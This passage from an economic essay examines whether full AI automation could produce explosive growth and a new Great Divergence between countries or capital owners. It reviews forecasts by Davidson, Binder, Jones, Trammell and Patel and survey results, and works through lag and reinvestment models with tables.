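growth = (output per unit of capital − impatience − depreciation) ÷ preference for steady consumption = (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.18

Households in this model invest 56 percent of output. If they invested 25 percent, with the same machines wearing out at the same rate, growth would be only 2.5 percent a year (0.25 × 0.50 − 0.10). Full automation makes very fast growth possible, but only for an economy that reinvests heavily. The diminishing returns that limited the gains from extra saving in the nineteenth century disappear if the machines need no workers.

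In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses input-output tables instead of growth models to calculate how fast factories, robots and power plants could reproduce themselves if AI did all the work and all output went into building more. The tables record what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. With 2017 production methods, output would double roughly every year.

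His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows how much practical obstacles slow this down. With free labour and factories running around the clock, the economy grows by 85 log points a year. Paying for robots and computers, using more expensive minerals and energy, and waiting for buildings to go up reduce that to 59. Letting people consume part of the output reduces it further to 32, which is still 38 percent a year. The third part of the series lets production methods adapt and puts the maximum much higher, with output doubling every four to eight months.

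Binder expects a slower start because the present economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Total production would take several years to double, and electricity generation about four. He also assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work, which he says current systems are not close to doing. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That is fair, since an input-output table can't show when, or whether, AI will replace workers.

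These estimates are less independent than they look. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, published Davidson's report, employs Binder and supported Erdil and Besiroglu's review. Binder also uses the same estimate of the brain's computing power as Erdil and Besiroglu. The estimates could still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the researchers were unconnected.

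### Bottlenecks, and the forecasts of most economists

The economist Benjamin Jones's review of Davidson's report, *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, calls growth of 30 percent a year "very unlikely". Jones rejects the argument that growth rates could rise tenfold because they have done so before, since that ratio depends on a poorly known ancient growth rate. If growth was once close to zero, the same reasoning would make almost any future rate look possible. A safer conclusion from the historical record is that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

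Jones's main objection is that an economy's growth depends on the things it is bad at producing. In 2018 a farmer with one combine harvester cut 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours, but corn is now so cheap that such productivity barely affects GDP. Computing power has improved by more than 30 percent a year for decades, while American productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. Even if self-driving cars replaced every driver, trips across town might take just as long.

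Davidson replied that economists in 1600 could have dismissed growth of 3 percent a year on the same grounds. He also argued that AI could raise everyone to the consumption of people who now spend a million dollars a year, a hundredfold increase, without much new infrastructure. The first point is a good reason not to rule out 30 percent growth just because it sounds absurd. The second is hard to believe, because people who spend that much own large houses, and giving everyone the same would mean building billions of them.

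Binder measures physical output, so he can accept much of what Jones says about GDP. If services such as haircuts and childcare stay scarce while factories multiply, a leader's share of world GDP could rise slowly even as its capacity to make machines and weapons grows very fast. GDP share would then lag behind power, as it did for China in 1840.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* treats Davidson's report and Erdil and Besiroglu's as useful thought experiments with limited methods. Most economists seem to share that caution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that closed in February 2026, the median forecast for American growth was 2.5 percent a year. Economists gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14 percent chance, and in that scenario their median growth forecast for 2050 was 3.5 percent, with an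 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent. The AI experts in the survey forecast 5.3 percent for the same scenario, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that anyone who predicts slow growth is implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. The survey is some evidence against this, because the economists expected modest growth even in its rapid scenario, where robots do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. They gave other reasons, including the years it takes to build power plants and the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity. Some may also have answered without fully accepting the premise.

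The forecasts for poorer countries support the argument from the precedent even less. Experts surveyed in June and July 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* expect rapid AI progress to bring growth in 2050 of 5 percent in advanced economies and about 6 percent in developing ones. Developing countries as a group would then still be gaining share, though more slowly than now. But the median expert also saw a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would grow by at least 10 percent.

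*The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) models the world economy and projects that, with transformative AI, the United States will have 25.3 percent of world GDP in 2100 and China 16.9 percent. The paper also finds no collapse in share like China's in the nineteenth century.

### A follower ten years behind

A country can lose share even if it eventually adopts every new technology. If two economies follow the same path of 2 percent annual growth, ten years apart, the leader is about 1.2 times as large as the follower. At 18 percent growth, the same lag makes the leader about 5 times as large.

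Rafael Latham-Proença modeled this idea for Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). In the model, the cost of automating a task falls steadily, and firms automate the task once a machine costs less than a person. Over 15 years, leading economies automate all remaining human tasks, and their growth rises from 2 to 18 percent a year. Poorer countries follow the same path ten years later, because their wages are low and their machines, credit and electricity are expensive. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but not one in Lilongwe who costs $2,000.

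The length of the lag depends on how fast machines get cheaper:

lag = years for machine costs to halve × log₂(relative cost disadvantage)

If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in the poorer country, and their cost halves every three years, the poorer country adopts them about ten years later. Latham-Proença checks this lag against Comin and Mestieri's data on earlier technologies. Poor countries got the internet, personal computers and mobile phones six to eight years after rich ones, and he adds a few years because poor countries also used these technologies less.

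The model compares a developing economy that adopts AI immediately with the same economy ten years late. Putting the central values into his equations gives this path:

| Year | AI's boost to growth, immediate adoption (points) | AI's boost to growth, ten-year lag (points) | Income with immediate adoption ÷ income with the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 16.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
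| 20 | 16.0 | 10.2 | 4.4 |
| 25 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 4.95 |

The 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China produce about a fifth of world output at market exchange rates. If AI adds 16 percentage points to annual growth, and these countries adopt it ten years late while everyone else adopts it immediately, output elsewhere grows by an extra factor of e^(0.16 × 10), or about 5, during the lag. The lag alone reduces the poorer countries' share to about a twentieth.

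They still become much richer. With the lag, average income rises from 4,200 dollars to about 22,000 in 25 years. Without it, income would reach about 108,000.

These results are fragile, as Latham-Proença acknowledges. If machines take over only half of the remaining human tasks, the final ratio is 1.8 instead of 4.95. A five-year lag gives a ratio of 2.2, and a twenty-year lag gives about 25. The lag and the speed of growth are also connected, because cheaper machines arrive sooner everywhere. If machine costs halved every 18 months, the leaders' transition and the followers' lag would both be half as long.

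A fixed lag also limits the loss, because the ratio between the two economies stops changing once both grow at 18 percent. According to Coefficient Giving, the gap could then stay at that level, close if the leaders' growth later slows, or keep widening if their growth keeps accelerating.

Rasmus Andersen, commenting on a draft, objected that many countries never finished industrializing in earlier industrial revolutions. Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Latham-Proença accepts that poorer countries could get a smaller boost as well as a later one, which would threaten their share of world output more than a delay alone. If the leaders automate everything and the followers stop halfway, the leaders would grow at 18 percent a year and the followers at 7.7. At that gap, a fall in share as large as China's historical one would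 take about 22 years, and the decline would continue for as long as the two growth rates lasted.

### How many elections a laggard would have

Governments usually face voters every four or five years, however fast the world economy is growing. The next table shows how long it would take for the world share of a laggard growing at 2 percent a year to fall as far as China's did.

| Growth in the rest of the world | Gap (log points) | Years for China's fall | Four-year terms |
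|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (economists' median for the US in 2050, rapid AI) | 1.5 | 159 | 40 |
| 5% (expert panel's median for advanced economies) | 2.9 | 80 | 20 |
| 18% (Korinek and Suh, already in log points) | 16 | 14 | 3.6 |
| 30% (Davidson's threshold) | 24 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| 45% (Hanson) | 35 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| 100% (output doubles every year) | 67 | 3.4 | 0.9 |

Under the economists' forecasts, a laggard would have generations to respond. At 30 percent annual growth, it would have two full terms of government and part of a third. It could change course in nine or ten annual budgets, but its size relative to the rest of the world would shrink by about 22 percent from one budget to the next. The European Union plans its spending in seven-year frameworks, and if it were the laggard, its relative size would shrink by a factor of more than five during one of them.

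Treaties can take even longer. The Uruguay Round of trade talks lasted from 1986 to 1994. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated for nearly five years before settling the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, although the final talks took less than two weeks.

At a growth gap of 24 log points a year, the country's relative size falls by a factor of 18 during the twelve years a child spends in school, from age six to eighteen. Schooling might matter less if AI systems could guide untrained workers through skilled jobs, as Davidson suggested in his reply to Jones, but the country would still need electricity and machines for those workers to use.

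Construction speeds up mainly for the leader. Most factories take one or two years to build, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Robot crews working around the clock might need three to six months, while a country without the robots would keep building at the old pace.

Even Meiji Japan's fast response took 27 years, from the Restoration of 1868 to the victory over China in 1895. China's growth gap in those years was about 1.7 points a year, enough for a 27-year delay to shrink a country's relative size by a little over a third. At a gap of 24 log points a year, the same delay would shrink it by a factor of about 700.

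Slow institutions would hold back the leaders too. Jones expects the owners of old equipment and workers with outdated skills to block change, which is one reason he doubts that growth could reach 30 percent a year. Binder answers that an automated economy needs only one place willing to allow it. If one American state bans the robots, companies can build the factories in another. A lagging country can't get around its own politics this way, because it loses share unless the change happens within its own borders.

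A country that delayed adoption would also get little warning. In the fixed-lag model, the lag lowers income by only about 4 percent after five years, far less than Nigeria's 2014 GDP revision. The ratio of income under immediate adoption to income under delayed adoption would rise from 1.08 to 1.4 during the term of a government in office from year 6 to year 10. It would reach 2.3 under the next government and 3.8 under the one after that. By the time the loss was unmistakable in the data, the easiest years for shortening the lag would have passed.

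## Whether the precedent carries over to an AI-driven economy

Whether AI opens a lasting gap between countries depends largely on what the leading country does with its technology. The Council of Economic Advisers wants the United States to dominate AI partly by exporting it, but Davidson argues in an essay for Forethought that a country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it exported little of its AI.

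### The American lead in January 2026

The Council ranks the United States first on most measures of AI, China second and the European Union third. The American lead is largest in money and hardware. Private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, though the Chinese public sector spent perhaps $56 billion in 2025. Between 2013 and 2024, private investors put more than $470 billion into AI in the United States and roughly $50 billion in the EU. In May 2025 the United States had about 74 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 percent of the total. Chinese developers train almost all their models on American hardware.

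The US lead in model performance is much smaller. The Council quotes a Microsoft estimate that seven countries have models among the world's best 200 and that the last of them, Israel, is 11 months behind the United States. AI use is spread even more widely. Only 19 percent of ChatGPT's traffic comes from the United States, and middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's AI use in 2024. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1 percent, partly because they lack electricity.

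Most of these figures show who makes AI, but shares of world output depend on how much more each country produces by using it. In 1910, Indian cotton mills had much the same machines as Lancashire's but produced far less per worker.

The Council doesn't forecast whether a second Great Divergence will come. Its highest estimate for AI short of full automation is a 45 percent gain in American GDP after ten years. If the United States got the full gain and other countries got none, its growth would be 3.7 percentage points a year higher for a decade, and its share of world output at PPP would rise from about 15 percent to 20 percent. The gap in growth rates would be twice as wide as China's was between 1820 and 1950, but it would last 10 years instead of 130.

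The Council's paper also argues for the Trump administration's policies on deregulation, energy and exports, which gives the Council a reason to stress the American lead. The exports would help other countries adopt AI. The EU, for example, has committed to buying $40 billion worth of American AI chips. But the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022.

### Davidson's argument that one country could outgrow the rest

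Davidson considers full automation, which the Council leaves out. His argument starts from the same feedback loop as his 2021 report, in which extra output pays for more AI workers. In his simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy:

growth rate = k × output

output after t years = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant. The larger country always grows faster, so its lead keeps widening.

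Suppose the leader's economy is 50 percent larger than its rival's. At today's growth of about 3 percent a year, that puts it 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead, but the gap in output widens. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large as its rival and produces over 99 percent of their joint output.

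Trade complicates this, because countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output at market exchange rates. If the countries producing the other 75 percent formed a bloc, it would outgrow the United States. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies. Davidson counts the United States, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia as just over half. At purchasing power parity, the United States, the EU and Japan have only about 32 percent, and Britain, Canada and Australia are far too small to bring the total to half.

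No country is self-sufficient. Advanced chips, for example, require machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and it could soon make up the loss if its output was doubling every year. It could also threaten to stop trading to get better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually.

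This reply depends on the break hurting everyone equally. If the leader started with 60 percent of world output, and its output fell to a quarter of its earlier level while everyone else's fell to half, its share would drop to 43 percent. A country that relied on many foreign suppliers could easily do worse than average.

Davidson is most convinced by the objection that followers can copy. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built its R1 model partly with training methods that American companies had developed. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph of how performance improved with more computation, which helped others reproduce the result. Customers can also train their own models on the answers of a model they pay to use, and they can take robots apart to see how they work.

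Companies in the leading country would also compete to sell abroad, because each seller would keep its profits while the whole country shared the loss of its lead. A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to forbid sales that made its own citizens richer. Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with "a concerted and well-coordinated effort" to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely candidates are a small group that had seized power in a coup, or a bloc of the United States and its allies that extended today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian states.

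A bloc like that would set a dangerous precedent for its members. If 51 of 100 equal partners can cut off the other 49 and outgrow them, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this might refuse to join. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country faces less of this risk because its government can stop regions from breaking away.

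Even a large lead might not last, since the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and the others would catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space first. Space offers far more energy than the Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the sun's output. The nearest historical parallel is Europe's use of American land, but that land gave several rival countries an advantage, and none of them ended up with most of the world's output.

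### Britain's eightfold rise

Davidson uses Britain to show that the United States could plausibly come to produce more than half of world output. He writes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar increase would take the United States to about 70 percent. Since a quarter of world output can't grow eightfold as a share, he instead multiplies the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's by eight, from 1 to 3 to 8 to 3.

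His footnote dates the rise from 1500 to 1900, and more than half of that period came before the Industrial Revolution. Maddison's *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D* puts Britain's share at 1.1 percent in 1500, 2.9 percent in 1700, 5.2 percent in 1820 and 9.1 percent in 1870, after which it declined. The choice of starting date changes the result a great deal:

| Period | Increase in Britain's share | American share after the same increase, from 25% (market rates) | The same, from 14.6% (PPP) |
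|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1870 | 8.0-fold | 73% | 58% |
| 1700–1870 | 3.2-fold | 51% | 35% |
| 1820–1870 | 1.7-fold | 37% | 23% |

If Britain's gain is measured from 1700, a matching gain would take the United States just past half of world output at market exchange rates but leave it well short at PPP. About half of Britain's gain after 1700, measured in logarithms, came from its growing share of world population. That part might carry over if AI systems count as extra workers.

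No country has produced more than a third of world output at any date in Maddison's data, which go back two thousand years. The closest were India at the start of the series and China in 1820, both because of their large populations. Davidson's growth model could still be right, but Britain's rise from 3 to 9 percent of world output is little evidence that a country could go from 25 percent to more than half.

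### Copying the leader, or being shut out

Britain tried to stop other countries from copying its machines. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, emigrated anyway in 1789, and by the end of 1790 he had copies of the machines running in Rhode Island. India received a British spinning mill in 1817 but still made almost no cloth in mills forty years later. The bans failed to stop a country that could use the machines well, and India fell behind mostly for reasons other than the bans. The nineteenth century therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if a leader could withhold its technology.

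AI may be easier to copy than a cotton mill, because software and published research travel quickly. Suppose a follower trailed the leader by 11 months in everything, like the seventh country in the Microsoft comparison. If the two economies were otherwise the same size, the leader's would be only about 27 percent larger at 30 percent growth a year, but nearly twice as large if output doubled every year. A country 11 months behind in AI models could be further behind in chips, power plants and factories, which take much longer to build.

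AI may also be easier to withhold. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. The owner of an AI model can rent it out over the internet without giving customers a copy, and can cut them off at any time. Davidson asks whether American companies could instruct their AI systems not to help foreigners copy their products. If AI did most of the research, fewer people would know the secrets, so fewer could take them to a new employer or sell them.

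How fast followers could copy the leader would depend mainly on the AI available to them. If only the leader had highly capable AI, engineers elsewhere would work at human speed on products that might be obsolete before they understood them. If followers could rent or build AI nearly as good, that AI could speed up copying as much as invention.

### Growth without cheap labour

Japan, South Korea and China all entered world markets with the help of low wages. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay from December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that poor countries could no longer do this under full automation. Poor countries have many workers and few machines, so an imported machine can raise output a lot. If machines no longer needed workers, an extra machine would be worth no more in a poor country than in a rich one. Relative incomes would then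 stay roughly proportional to each country's initial capital per person. Countries rich in natural resources might still catch up somewhat, as the Gulf states may be doing by attracting American data centres.

Low wages would not help a country compete in a fully automated economy, just as they did not save India's hand spinners from British machines. In this respect such an economy would resemble the nineteenth century more than the late twentieth. The years before full automation could be quite different. Davidson expects that companies will want human workers and existing factories to carry out what AI designs, and most of both are outside the United States. A country like Vietnam or Germany might do very well for a time. Its later success would depend on whether it had used the extra income to buy its own machines.

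Countries that fell behind could still benefit from cheaper goods, as Indian buyers of British cloth did. Suppose a country spends 40 percent of its income on imports and their prices fall by 80 percent. It can now buy everything it bought before with 68 percent of its income, so its purchasing power has risen by almost half without any growth in output. But it still has to export something to pay for its imports. If goods made by foreign robots undercut its own manufactured goods, it may have to rely on minerals, energy, farm goods or tourism.

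### Output made in one country and owned in another

GDP measures what is produced in a country, regardless of who owns the factories. Suppose an American company runs a robot factory in Germany that adds 100 to German output and sends 60 of it home as profit. German GDP rises by 100, but Germans' income rises by only 40. Germany could therefore keep its share of world output while foreigners came to own much of its economy. Unlike China's falling share, which appears in the historical estimates, a loss of this kind would hardly show in GDP.

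Davidson leaves open whether American companies could collect most of the profit from production abroad and use it to buy up the world's factories. If several AI companies competed for German customers, German firms might keep most of the gain. The German government could also tax American-owned factories in Germany or change the rules they operate under. That power depends on a country's independence, and Qing China was not independent enough to set its own tariffs.

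Nuclear weapons can now give a country with a small economy a defense that Qing China lacked. North Korea, for example, produces a tiny share of world output but is very dangerous to invade. Davidson deliberately leaves military matters out of his essay, so it doesn't show that a country with 90 percent of world output could control the rest. Very advanced technology might eventually let the leading country destroy or intercept an opponent's nuclear weapons. Until then, a nuclear state that lost output share would probably lose less power than China did, but most countries have no nuclear weapons.

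### Two owners whose AI systems obey them

Davidson also asks whether one company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's productive capital, which he puts at about 400 trillion dollars. If it started with 1 trillion dollars and had nine months before rivals caught up, its capital would have to double every month. He expects capital to double about once a year soon after AI matches human abilities, and at that rate the company would have only 1.7 trillion dollars after nine months. He has since written that the company could have more capable AI by that stage, so he finds the idea more plausible but still unlikely.

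An owner can also lose share when no one has a monopoly, as in the earlier example of the spender and the reinvestor. In a starker version, both again start with 100 and earn 20 percent a year after replacing worn-out machines, but the spender consumes half of the return and the reinvestor consumes none.

| Year | Spender's wealth | Spender's yearly spending | Reinvestor's wealth | Spender's share of the total |
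|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 259 | 26 | 619 | 30% |
| 20 | 673 | 67 | 3,834 | 15% |
| 30 | 1,745 | 174 | 23,738 | 7% |

With a yearly return r, the reinvestor's wealth as a multiple of the spender's is:

((1 + r) ÷ (1 + r/2))^t

At a return of 20 percent, the spender's wealth halves relative to the reinvestor's every eight years, compared with every 29 years at a return of 5 percent. The spender therefore loses ground faster in a faster-growing economy, even if neither owner changes behaviour.

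Suppose that after twenty years the reinvestor also starts spending half of the return. Both fortunes then grow at 10 percent a year, so the spender's share stays at 15 percent. In the first year the reinvestor can spend 383 and the spender 67, and within two years the reinvestor will have spent more in total. The spender can regain share only by saving a larger part of the return than the reinvestor does.

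Few people would live on nothing for twenty years, but a company, a state or a person with other income might reinvest everything one business earns. In a discussion with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel also suggested that some people or AIs might value accumulating wealth for its own sake. Trammell and Patel argue that the motive hardly matters, because owners who keep saving more than others will eventually receive most of the income.

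### What history says about the two owners

In the nineteenth century, diminishing returns limited how far extra saving could put one country ahead of another. Trammell and Patel argue that they also limited inequality within countries, because accumulating capital lowered returns and raised wages. They think full automation would end this effect. If they are right, a country that spends rather than saves would be at greater risk of falling behind than the nineteenth-century precedent suggests.

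History is also weak evidence about how much thrift matters, because reinvestment probably explains no more than a third of the historical gap in income per person. The two-owner example leaves out unequal technology, which was the main cause of that gap.

The Great Divergence is a closer precedent if some owners of capital earn higher returns than others. Trammell and Patel report that America's largest university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, partly because they could hire better managers. Small investors also have little access to private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. If two owners started with equal wealth and reinvested everything, but one earned 22 percent a year and the other 20, the second owner's share of their combined wealth would fall from 50 to 42 percent in twenty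 years.

Many people would start with much less than either owner. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and 42 percent owned no shares in 2022. If AI took over their work, they would be more like India's hand spinners, who lost their income, than like the spender, who keeps getting richer.

A principal's share of wealth also wouldn't necessarily indicate when its power was at risk. China lost the First Opium War while its economy was still much larger than Britain's. Two owners with equal wealth could likewise have unequal power if one held houses and the other held data centres, robot factories or the only supply of some vital part. The second owner might be able to dictate terms long before owning most of the wealth.

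Two replies to Trammell and Patel question how much such examples can settle. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, by the economist Brian Albrecht (2026), examines their claims that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a progressive global tax on capital is then essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht found it hard to keep track of the separate issues, such as how fast machines wear out, whether investors earn different returns and who really pays a tax. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that people in these debates often leave key assumptions unstated. The two-owner example assumes, for instance, that returns stay at 20 percent as machines multiply and that the courts keep protecting the smaller fortune.

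In the example, a tax that took half of the reinvestor's return each year, and none of the spender's, would keep their shares equal. Taking half of both returns would only slow the change, so that the spender's relative wealth halved every fifteen years instead of every eight. A government could impose the first kind of tax on two owners in the same country, but two countries have no shared government to impose it. Nobody could tax Manchester's mills for the benefit of Bengal's spinners unless Britain agreed.
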